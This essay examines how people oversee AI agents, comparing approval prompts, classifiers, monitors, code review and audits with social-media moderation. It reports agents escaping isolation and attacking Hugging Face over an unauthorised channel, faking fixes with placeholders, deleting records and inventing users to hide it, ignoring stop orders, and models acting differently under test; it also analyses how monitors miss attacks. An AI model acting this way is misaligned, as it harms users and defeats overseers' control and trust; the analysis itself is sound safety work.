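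Most commands are routine, so an approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that the review is nominal. The comparison with plans is also weaker than it looks, because a user may reject a safe plan to get a different design. The number of users who have turned the prompts off is more telling. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts disabled entirely.

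As Claude Code users gain experience, they more often let it run without approving any of its actions. Users with fewer than 50 sessions do this in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions do it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of runs compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks they have switched from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in when needed.

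That is plausible, but interruptions are a poor measure of safety because they don't show how often someone prevented harm. Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases). In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users stopped it because they already had the help they needed. Runs without prompts also tend to last longer, which gives users more time to interrupt them.

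Among Anthropic's other customers, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so people are less involved in the tasks where a mistake may be hardest to spot.

#### Software that approves the actions

In Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code, a classifier, rather than the user, checks each action. The classifier is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed at something outside the user's working environment. After a block, Claude usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

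On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's paid plans. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most of its Claude apps would follow within a week. Administrators at large companies get notice before the change reaches them.

To compare the classifier with human approval, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic published enough of the results to work out the whole table:

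| | Tester rejected | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89.0%. If a command had needed approval from both, the two together would have caught 89.6%, so the human check would have added almost nothing. The testers rejected only 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, where they could have helped most, compared with 15% of those it caught. They also became less careful as they went on, rejecting about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

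The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by clicking "approve", and people protecting their own files might do better. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. Still, the gap is so large that these problems are unlikely to explain all of it. More importantly, Anthropic gives no matching figure for harmless commands, so the study doesn't show how often the classifier blocks work it should allow.

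Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, another model graded the harm, and the analysis left out unflagged sessions.

The software developer Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but notes that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. If agents took 100 million actions a day and one in 100,000 was dangerous, a classifier with that miss rate would let through about 110 dangerous actions daily. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommends using auto mode in isolated environments, where a mistake can do less damage. For high-stakes changes to live systems, the company still advises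 people to review the actions themselves.

### Reviewing finished work

Programmers have long reviewed one another's code before it goes into use. One programmer submits a proposed set of changes, called a pull request, and a colleague comments on it, approves it or asks for corrections. If the team accepts the changes, it merges them into the main code. People can review an agent's work the same way, so they don't have to watch every step.

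He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied code review at a medium-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, AI had written about 90% of new pull requests, and each active developer was submitting 44.3 a month, 2.09 times the number in early 2025.

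The company's total output of pull requests grew even more, to 3.1 times the earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share in which a person wrote a comment, rather than just clicking "approve", fell from about 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

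After the change, people commented on more pull requests, but the number that nobody reviewed grew much faster. For every 100 pull requests before the change, there were 310 after it. The number with a written human comment rose from about 39 to 65, while the number with no human review rose from about 11 to 99.

#### What stayed flat

The usual signs of quality barely changed. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell gradually from 91% to 85%. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the codebase than to open a new feature there.

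These figures are good evidence against a sudden collapse in code quality. If AI had filled the product with obvious faults, engineers would have reverted many more changes. But the merge rate can't show whether the code was good, because the review that determines it had become more automated and perhaps more lenient. A revert happens only after someone notices a problem. If 2% of pull requests contained a security flaw that nobody would discover for a year, both rates would look the same as if there were no flaws.

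The number of faults can also grow while the fault rate stays flat. If 2% of pull requests are faulty, 1,000 pull requests include 20 faulty ones and 3,100 include 62. He and colleagues had no data on outages or on how hard the code would be to maintain, and they don't claim to have ruled out long-term damage.

#### Do reviewers treat AI's code differently?

At this company, AI-written pull requests were as likely to get a human review as others by the same author, after adjusting for size and date. They got about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merge. Reviewers therefore don't seem to have approved AI-written code without scrutiny. But as the volume grew, they had less attention to give to everyone's code.

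Studies of public code are less consistent. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments on average than those by people, although teams merged the agents' pull requests faster. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person and an AI together received no explicit review before being closed. The studies cover different projects and use different definitions. Raw comment counts may also include remarks by review bots, which made about half of all comments at the company that He and colleagues studied.

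*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations, including many prominent AI developers. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI. The rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. Weighting the figures by contributor removed this gap, so it may come from a few people who submit a lot of AI-written code with little review.

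#### Fifty workflows and one engineer

Jarred Sumner's rewrite of Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript, shows how much agent work one person can supervise. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used Claude to translate more than half a million lines of code from one programming language to another. He was the only engineer supervising about 50 agent workflows over 11 days, with up to four running at once and around 64 agents working at the busiest times.

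The result added just over a million lines. Reading one line a second for eight hours a day would have taken Sumner 35 days, so he mostly supervised the process. For each agent that wrote code, at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong. These reviewers saw the changes but not the reasoning behind them. Sumner read samples of the code beside the original and checked that the reviewers were catching real discrepancies. When something went wrong, he changed the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. For example, when agents made errors disappear by replacing the faulty functions with empty placeholders, he told the reviewers to reject such workarounds.

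He merged the new version only after it had passed Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million individual checks. The new version still introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. One broke a feature only in the build meant for release, because a necessary step was inside a check that the new language removes from release builds.

Nineteen is a small number for a project of this size, and Sumner reports that the new version also fixes 128 old bugs. But a translation is unusually easy to check, because the old program showed what the new one should do and the tests already existed. An agent that designs a new product or writes a legal brief has nothing comparable to check its work against. Sumner also works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the model he used.

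### Monitors that call a person

Reviewing the result comes too late to prevent any harm the agent did while working. A monitor can flag cases during the run, and people need to review only those.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why the company built a monitor for a model that can work alone for very long periods. During internal use, the model took unwanted actions that tests before deployment had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on these failures and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long runs.

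OpenAI's new monitor reviews the whole run so far, whereas a check on individual actions can miss their combined effect. For example, an agent might open a customer list, turn it into a spreadsheet and email the spreadsheet to an outside address. Each step is ordinary office work, but together they may leak private data. If the monitor finds signs that the model is crossing a boundary, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue.

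OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It gives no detection rate, and the replays covered only failures it already knew about. After several weeks of renewed use, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards, but it would have missed any that neither its monitoring nor its staff noticed.

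OpenAI deliberately made the first version of the monitor cautious, and has since tried to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Too many alerts would recreate the problem with approval prompts. Suppose 64 agents each take 1,000 actions a day and a monitor flags 1% of them. Reviewing the 640 alerts at 50 seconds each would take one person almost nine hours. It also matters who gets the alerts. The user probably understands the task best, but also wants it finished, and may be too willing to let the agent continue.

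### Two failures of detection

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing several models' hacking abilities with some safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models escaped an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, used an unauthorised channel between 7 and 13 July.

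The attack went on for days, so there was time to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, ten days before the attack began. The company missed or failed to act on several such warnings. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) adds that OpenAI learned it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

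OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* argues that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. If that is right, OpenAI had suitable tools but did not use them where it was testing dangerous abilities. The alert in June also needed someone with the time and authority to investigate it, so a better detector alone would not have been enough. To address both problems, OpenAI plans to monitor the reasoning that models write out as they work, improve its alerts and handle incident response through one central process.

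The other case took longer to discover. On 18 June, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance program. OpenAI learned of this only in August, at least six weeks later, and reported it on 10 September, 12 weeks after the access. Either no monitor flagged the access at the time, or an alert failed to reach anyone who understood it. Either way, a person's power to pause the agents didn't help because nobody knew there was a reason to use it.

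### Outside evaluators

A developer can't reliably report agent behaviour that it fails to notice, which is one reason to involve outsiders. Outsiders can also test the safeguards before anything goes wrong. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to insert artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and see whether auto mode caught them. Apollo showed Anthropic some of the attacks that auto mode missed and withheld others. After Anthropic improved auto mode's classifier, it caught about half of the withheld attacks but missed about 2% of those it had caught before. Across both sets, the share it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

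Keeping some attacks secret was a good choice, because Anthropic couldn't adjust the classifier to fit them. The 7% figure doesn't apply to normal use, since Apollo chose attacks that were likely to succeed.

Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tested whether instructions hidden in web pages and other material could turn an agent against its user. It tried 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. By the rule of three, the true success rate is probably below 0.4% if all the attempts were independent. But ten attempts at the same scenario aren't really independent, and counting only the 72 scenarios raises the bound to about 4%. The test is also weak evidence about auto mode itself, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models without it. Anthropic commissioned this test too, and published the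 results of both.

#### Six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let outsiders investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe six days of work at the company's offices. Two of them work for METR, which tests the abilities and risks of AI systems, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They write that, apart from the redactions they mention, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI (2026) says it also had advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, check its understanding of what the models had done.

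Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, which excluded the alert of 27 June. The investigators could reconstruct how the agents behaved during the attack, but their assignment did not cover why nobody had acted on the earlier alert.

METR has since called for deeper independent investigations of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what these should cover, including which safeguards were active, whether agents tried to deceive people, whether a particular part of their training caused the behaviour, and whether the company's planned remedies would work. METR acknowledges this could take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower inquiry could establish the basic facts sooner.

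#### From invitations to duties

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to hosting embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working within the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match this, the news agency ANI reported. Evaluators already there when an incident begins could follow up an alert within hours, whereas METR and Redwood arrived after the attack was over. But both promises are voluntary, and their value depends on details such as whether evaluators can choose what to examine and publish their findings without the company's consent.

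Illinois will require outside audits of AI developers from 2028. An auditor could confirm that a company has monitors and a written plan for incidents, and still miss a failure like the one in June. To catch that kind of failure, the auditor would have to sample past alerts and trace who received each one, how long they took to respond and what they did.

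## Which lessons from moderation carry over to AI agents?

Sampling past alerts is much like the sampling audits that platforms run on posts. But each moderation practice depends on certain conditions, and agents meet some of them less well than posts do, so a practice that works for posts may not work for agents.

| Condition | In moderation | With AI agents | Practice that depends on it most |
|---|---|---|---|
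| Many similar cases | Reviewers have labelled huge numbers of posts under each rule | Routine actions are plentiful, but disasters are rare and varied | Triage |
| Independent errors | Most posts have nothing to do with one another | Later steps in a run build on earlier ones | Random samples |
| Reversible outcomes | A platform can restore a post, though perhaps too late | Nobody can take back a sent email or a leaked file | Escalation |
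| Items a reviewer can judge quickly | Many posts take seconds or a few minutes | One action may make sense only after reading the whole run | Human review |
| Injured parties who notice | Users learn that their post is gone | Outsiders may not know that an agent was involved | Appeals |
| A system that does not respond to being watched | A classifier gives a post the same score during an audit | A model may behave differently in a test | Outside audit |

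### Triage with few examples

Moderation software can estimate how likely a post is to break a rule because reviewers have judged many similar posts. But a disaster caused by an agent may be the first of its kind. If one agent deletes a database and another emails a customer list to the wrong address, examples of the first mistake will do little to help a monitor recognise the second.

A company can still rank actions by how much damage they could do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends matching human intervention to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Meta's ranking formula similarly considers severity, but it also includes an estimate of how likely a violation is. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, apply the same idea to whole deployments. An agent that checks loan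 applications for compliance needs more monitoring than one that summarises meetings, but they say companies currently decide what to monitor based on engineering budgets.

Triage also saves computing. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the extra computing needed for one set of safety classifiers from 23% to about 1%. It ran a lightweight check on all traffic and a more intensive analysis only on the small share that the check flagged. As with posts, anything the first check wrongly passes gets no further analysis.

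Ranking also has to cover whole runs, as OpenAI's monitor does. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes an investor whose coding agent deleted 1,206 records of executives on the ninth day of a project and made up 4,000 users to hide the damage. Huang argues that each step looked plausible and that nothing checked whether the user had meant to authorise the whole sequence.

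The Singapore document also suggests that companies relax approval requirements as agents prove reliable. That makes sense for common mistakes, but it is risky for rare ones. If an agent has taken 10,000 actions without a disaster, its true disaster rate could still be as high as 300 per million actions, by the rule of three.

### Ten disasters in a million actions

Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, ten of which are disastrous, and its staff can read 2,000 a day. A random sample of 2,000 would have about a 2% chance of containing even one disaster. On most days staff would find none, and could conclude only that the disaster rate was probably below 0.15%, or 1,500 actions a day. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one disaster, they would have to read about 300,000 actions, which would take 150 days, and the agents would cause 1,500 disasters in that time.

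Suppose a monitor chooses the 2,000 actions and includes six of the ten disasters. That is 300 times as many as a random sample would contain on average. Reviewers would still have to read more than 300 harmless actions for each disaster, so they might miss some of the six.

As with posts, reviewers learn nothing about the other 998,000 actions from the ones the monitor selects, but they can find common problems by checking a random sample. If agents falsely reported that a test had passed in 1% of actions, and the monitor didn't recognise this as a problem, a random sample of 200 actions a day would include about two examples.

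The company could therefore give 1,800 of its daily reviews to the monitor's choices and 200 to a random sample. Even if the six disasters were spread evenly through the monitor's selection, the company would miss only 0.6 of a disaster a day on average by dropping the lowest-ranked 200, and fewer if the monitor ranked well. If 30 days of random reviews, 6,000 in all, found no disasters, the upper bound on the disaster rate would fall to 0.05%, or 500 a day, which is still far too high to show that the agents are safe.

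It may be better to sample only from actions that could cause a disaster. About 8,000 of the million actions that Anthropic examined appeared irreversible. If all ten disasters were among 8,000 such actions, a random sample of 2,000 would contain 2.5 of the disasters on average and have a 94% chance of containing at least one. This method requires a reliable way to tell which actions are irreversible, but it doesn't require examples of past disasters. It would miss a data leak made up of ordinary steps if the software classed each step as harmless.

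### Fifty actions from one run

The calculations so far treat the 2,000 actions as independent. But if a reviewer has to read the whole run to understand one action, the company may fill its sample with 40 runs of 50 actions each. Actions in the same run tend to be right or wrong together, so they carry less information than actions from separate runs. The usual approximation is

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

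where n is the number of actions in the sample, m is the number from each run and r is the correlation between errors in the same run. If r is 0, a mistake in one action makes others in that run no more likely. If r is 1, all the actions in a run are right or all are wrong. With a correlation of 0.5, the sample is worth 2,000 / 25.5, or about 78 independent actions. By the rule of three, a clean sample would then put the error rate below roughly 3.8%, or 38,000 actions a day, instead of 1,500.

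In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) give an example of how such errors arise. They observed a biology laboratory that tested agents on fruit fly movement data. Some of the software counted video frames from zero and some from one. If an agent moved data between the two without adjusting the frame numbers, every label shifted by one frame and could be attached to the wrong moment. The code still ran without errors and the graph looked plausible. A reviewer who checked 50 of those labels would have learned about only one mistake.

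Moderation has correlated errors too. One bad entry in a matching bank removed every copy of the Colombian cartoon. But a platform can avoid most of the problem by drawing 2,000 posts from 2,000 users and having reviewers judge most of them separately. With agents, drawing one action from each of 2,000 runs gives a more informative sample but may leave reviewers without the context to judge each action.

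### Monitors that share a blind spot

If one monitor misses four of ten disasters, a company might add a second monitor. If the second had the same miss rate and its errors were independent of the first's, it would catch 2.4 of those four on average, leaving 1.6. If it had mostly the same weaknesses as the first and caught only one of the four, three would remain.

Evidence from other tasks suggests that AI models often share weaknesses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' mistakes are correlated, especially when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. A more capable monitor could therefore make fewer mistakes, but those it still makes could be harder for another model to catch.

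Using a different type of software for the second monitor may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of automated judge on grading tasks. The language models repeated nearly all of the other judge's confident errors, so combining the two brought only small gains. Some of these apparent errors may reflect disagreement among the human raters. None of these results directly measures how well monitors catch dangerous actions, but they are a good reason to test monitors together before relying on a second one.

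Agents built on the same model can also fail together. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), which assesses a safety argument by Google DeepMind, lists this as one way AI systems differ from human employees. It also warns that AI may help write the monitors and logging systems that later oversee AI. A fault in the model could then affect both the work and the records people use to check it.

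### Escalation before the damage

Meta can restore a post after a specialist overrules its removal, even if the user has lost most of the audience because of the delay. Once an agent has sent a payment or published private data, a specialist may only be able to limit the harm. Irreversible actions therefore have to be escalated before the agent takes them.

Slow human review is usually less of a problem for agents than for posts, because an agent can usually stop and wait for an answer, while a viral post keeps spreading as it waits in a queue. Even a wait of a day or two would rarely do much harm unless the task was urgent, though it would annoy the user.

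A pause for human approval has to work even if the agent ignores instructions. Huang describes a researcher at Meta who gave an agent access to her email. It began deleting messages in bulk and continued after she told it to stop, until she shut down the process herself. Ordinary software that blocks deletion until someone approves it would have been a better safeguard than relying on the model to follow instructions.

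Finding a qualified reviewer may be harder than pausing the agent. On a social media platform, specialists apply one set of rules to everyone's posts. Agents work in many professions, and a central safety team can't be expert in all of them. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank that uses agents to process new clients. When a monitor flags a possible violation, the reviewer may have to decide whether the agent made a defensible judgment or discriminated against the client. Passi and Singh therefore want organisations to give overseers authority, time and knowledge of the subject. If nobody qualified responds to its alerts, a monitor offers little more than the front-line review that Meta's escalation tiers were meant to improve on.

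### Can a reviewer judge an agent's work quickly?

Many posts are short enough for a reviewer to see everything relevant at once. An agent's finished work may look just as simple even though the process behind it was long. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents answered a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents gave the names of two cities after exchanging 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at an ordinary pace.

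Checking only the answer can miss a bad method. In another task at the biology laboratory, an agent was supposed to calculate each fly's average speed and then average those speeds across the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at nearly the group's average speed, so the agent's answer passed the automated check. Researchers noticed the shortcut only when they examined how the agent got its answer.

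Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people catch such mistakes. They asked 36 people to each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. The researchers had warned participants that those checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed just 28 of 71 hidden defects. In 79% of the tasks where they failed, participants rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five.

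Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The extra time may not have caused the success, since fixing a defect also takes time. But if each review needed 10.8 minutes, 2,000 reviews would take about 51 people a seven-hour day, compared with four people at 50 seconds per review.

Experience with programming helped, although the groups were small. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects, and the six beginners fixed 17%. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference, so a company's heaviest users of agents may not be its best reviewers.

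The study also has a lesson for companies that plant errors to keep reviewers alert. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, and overall participants did no better after an obvious failure than before one. If the effect is real, a planted error may improve attention only briefly, so it is more useful for measuring reviewers than for training them.

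#### Losing the skill to review

Moderators practise judging posts all day, whereas someone who supervises an agent may stop doing the work that taught them to judge it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising agents can gradually make people worse at it. They also worry that if tired users approve bad actions and a developer trains the next model on those approvals, the model may learn that the actions were right.

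How fast these skills decline is uncertain, because theirs is a position paper and much of the evidence comes from other kinds of automation. They recommend rotating overseers, training them to recognise fatigue and adding deliberate pauses at important points. A practical obstacle, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), is that developers often have to supervise agents across several projects under time pressure.

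Better tools could make an agent's work quicker to judge. The lead researcher on the laboratory's fly project used a simple graph of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so if the two lines didn't alternate, something had gone wrong earlier. The researcher could spot a serious mistake at a glance, without reading the log. But the graph could look normal even when every label was off by one frame, so a quick check works only for the mistakes it was designed to show.

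### When the reviewer knows less than the system

Moderation is difficult mostly because there are too many posts. An ordinary person with enough time and context can usually judge a single post. AI agents may also do work that the available reviewers can't judge properly, however long they take.

Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) introduced it as the problem of training a system when the real objective is impractical to evaluate often. For example, a person might be able to judge a cleaning robot's work thoroughly once a day but not after every movement. The robot would have to learn from that limited feedback without exploiting whatever the person didn't check. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined scalable oversight as supervising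 systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task needs.

Several methods try to make this easier:

- In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a person judges the arguments.
- In process supervision, people or software assess each step of the reasoning as well as the final answer.
- In recursive reward modelling, people train models to help evaluate other models on harder tasks.

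In some experiments, judges did better with a debate than with one side's argument. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises studies that compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. When the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, judges were less accurate than in debates, and many human judges erred because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. Someone who reads only an agent's summary of its work is in a similar position. The agent that Huang describes, for example, deleted the executives' records and then wrongly told the investor that he couldn't recover them.

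Process supervision would be a natural way to catch the agent that used one fly to represent the group. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that in mathematical reasoning, supervising steps can work better than supervising only results. But steps in a business negotiation may not be clearly right or wrong the way steps in a proof are.

These methods are still far from solving the problem for agents. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of the field, says that the evidence for debate is mainly theoretical and that the evidence for process supervision comes mostly from mathematics and code. It also says it is too early to rank the methods for agents in real use. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites research in which weaker models could judge stronger ones in some settings but failed when the gap in ability was too large. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from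 Automated AI Research* found no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

Combining a person with a model does not guarantee better decisions either. According to *READY or Not* (2026), an analysis of 106 studies found that such combinations did worse on average than the better of the person or the model alone. A company should therefore test the person and the monitor together, as Anthropic did in its experiment with planted commands.

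Moderation's lessons for AI agents are mainly about handling volume. *Comprehension Audits* predicts that volume will overwhelm human oversight long before AI's work becomes too difficult for experts to understand. Moderation offers little guidance on judging work beyond a reviewer's abilities.

### Appeals need someone who notices

If an agent deletes someone's files, that person may notice and complain, as users do when a post disappears. But if an agent leaks a customer's data, the customer may never find out, and if it misreads a loan application, the applicant may see only a refusal. These cases resemble violations that moderators miss, which are hard to find through appeals.

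A company could make appeals more useful by telling people when an agent took part in a decision about them and how to reach someone who can change it. *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations* (Carozza and Nossel, 2025) proposes something similar for chatbots, with people able to object to false or harmful output, get a reply and reach a human in cases of severe harm. For agents, the right to object would have to extend to people who never used the product.

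One benefit of correlated errors is that a single complaint about an agent can reveal a mistake that other agents running the same model may also have made. The company can then search its records for similar actions and contact the other people affected. It could also count how often users undo a particular kind of action, which could reveal faults even when nobody complains. Software could then suspend the agent's permission to take that action until someone has investigated, much like the rule that pauses a matching-bank entry after successful appeals.

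An appeal can't reverse every outcome. Deleted files can sometimes be restored from a backup, but a leaked document can't be made secret again once a competitor has read it. When harm is irreversible, an appeal can do more to prevent the same harm to others than to help the person who complained.

### Auditing a system that may recognise a test

A moderation classifier will score posts supplied by an outside auditor as it would score them on the platform. But researchers have found that AI models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently during it. A clean result in a staged test is therefore weaker evidence about an agent than about a classifier.

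Auditors can reduce this problem by sampling records of real work, but they need access to those records. A platform holds its own posts and moderation decisions, but Srikumar and Nguyen point out that information about one agent's work can be divided among several companies. They suggest a shared format for recording which model and tools the agent used and what data it accessed, with limits on who can see the records and for how long. Passi and Singh say organisations that use agents should secure audit rights, including access to incident records.

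An outside reviewer can also find gaps in a company's safety argument without testing the model. The external review of Google DeepMind's argument found that the company had asserted, but not demonstrated, that human oversight of AI inside the company would work at least as well as oversight of employees.

Another possibility is to audit people's understanding. *Comprehension Audits* proposes that independent auditors choose an important piece of AI research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI, as in an oral exam. Each key aspect would have to be understood by at least one of them. If they failed, the company would have to pause that work, and any release that depended on it, until they understood it.

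Staff may do better work if they know about the audit. The paper cites an experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more carefully and trusted automation less readily. Companies would still have to accept an expensive pause when staff failed the examination, which is probably a bigger obstacle than holding it. A good explanation would show only that someone understood the work well enough to have a chance of noticing a problem, not that the work was safe.

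### Model, warning or poor analogy?

People who worked on platform safety have begun to apply their experience to AI. In an early example, the World Economic Forum (2024) warned that AI teams might not know the established procedures for handling illegal content. The value of this experience depends on whether moderation is a model to follow, a warning or a poor analogy.

#### The case for following it

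Vykhrest (2025), who worked on platform safety at TikTok, argues in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* that AI companies could quickly learn what platforms took two decades to discover. Her recommendations include assessing risks before launch, building experts into safety teams and involving the people a product might harm. Global platforms, for example, began to include regional specialists after early systems removed too much content in some places and too little in others.

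Carozza and Nossel compare Meta's roughly 80 pages of public standards for social media posts with its published policy for the use of Meta AI, which was just over three pages long in late 2025. They expect briefly worded bans on things like impersonation to raise the same difficult questions that moderators already face. Both are members of the Oversight Board, so they have an interest in promoting this kind of outside oversight, but their point about vague rules doesn't depend on the Board's success.

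The best argument for using moderation as a model is that many of its methods work for reasons unrelated to social media. The mathematics of random sampling is the same for an AI agent's actions as for posts, and reviewers of either need enough time and the authority to disagree. An AI company can adopt these methods without assuming that platforms used them well.

#### The case for avoiding its mistakes

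Vykhrest also treats social media as a warning. She says early policies were often reactions to crises, and platforms took years to set up a shared system for identifying terrorist content despite years of Islamic State posts. By then, companies had to add safeguards to services already in use around the world, which she considers far more expensive and less effective than designing them in from the start.

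AI companies may be repeating this order of events. Srikumar and Nguyen report that tools for taking direct action, such as editing files or making transactions, rose from 27% to 65% of the tools agents used between November 2024 and February 2026. They argue that companies are deploying agents at a scale that no mature system yet exists to monitor. In March 2026, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive company and user data for two hours before anyone caught it.

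The warning also covers oversight that exists but has little effect. Platforms could point to their human reviewers while giving them too little time, and to successful appeals without fixing what caused the mistakes. An AI company could likewise point to approval prompts and alerts that have little effect. Douek's argument that the most important choices come before any individual decision also applies to agents, since a company decides what an agent may access and what records it keeps before the agent starts work.

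#### The case against the comparison

*Speed-Running Content Moderation*, by a writer who worked on generative AI safety at Meta, describes that job as going through fifteen years of moderation decisions at high speed. But it argues that AI removes much of what made moderation manageable. Platforms could find coordinated abuse by watching the speed and pattern of sharing, while a conversation with a chatbot usually involves one person. There is also no existing post to take down, because the model writes each answer while the user waits.

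This objection applies less to agents than to chatbots because agents leave a trail of commands, file changes and messages that a monitor can search for unusual patterns. The unauthorised channel that OpenAI's agents used before and during the Hugging Face attack was one such pattern.

A more serious difference is the range of things agents can do. Moderation software chooses from a short list of actions, such as removing a post, demoting it or leaving it up. Its mistakes can cause great harm, especially when it misses a threat, but the company knows in advance which actions it can take. An agent may combine permitted actions in ways nobody expected. For this reason, Mondaq's *Governing AI That Acts, Part 2* argues that organisations prepared to govern AI content are not prepared to govern AI action. When AI only gives advice, a person still has to act on it.

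Cybersecurity may be a closer comparison, because its specialists look for rare, harmful events in huge activity records. Srikumar and Nguyen say these specialists learned to sample network traffic, for instance by logging one packet in 1,000, and to monitor the riskiest places more closely. But security teams still struggle with limited attention too. Analysts receive thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss important ones.

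Security specialists also limit what a program can do, so that they don't have to catch every mistake. If a company prevents agents from deleting anything without a backup, it won't permanently lose data through a deletion that a monitor would have missed. Srikumar and Nguyen support such limits but point out that the limits work only against failures someone has predicted. In the million-action example, the company could prohibit kinds of disaster it had already seen, but it would still need monitoring, random samples and complaints to learn about new ones.
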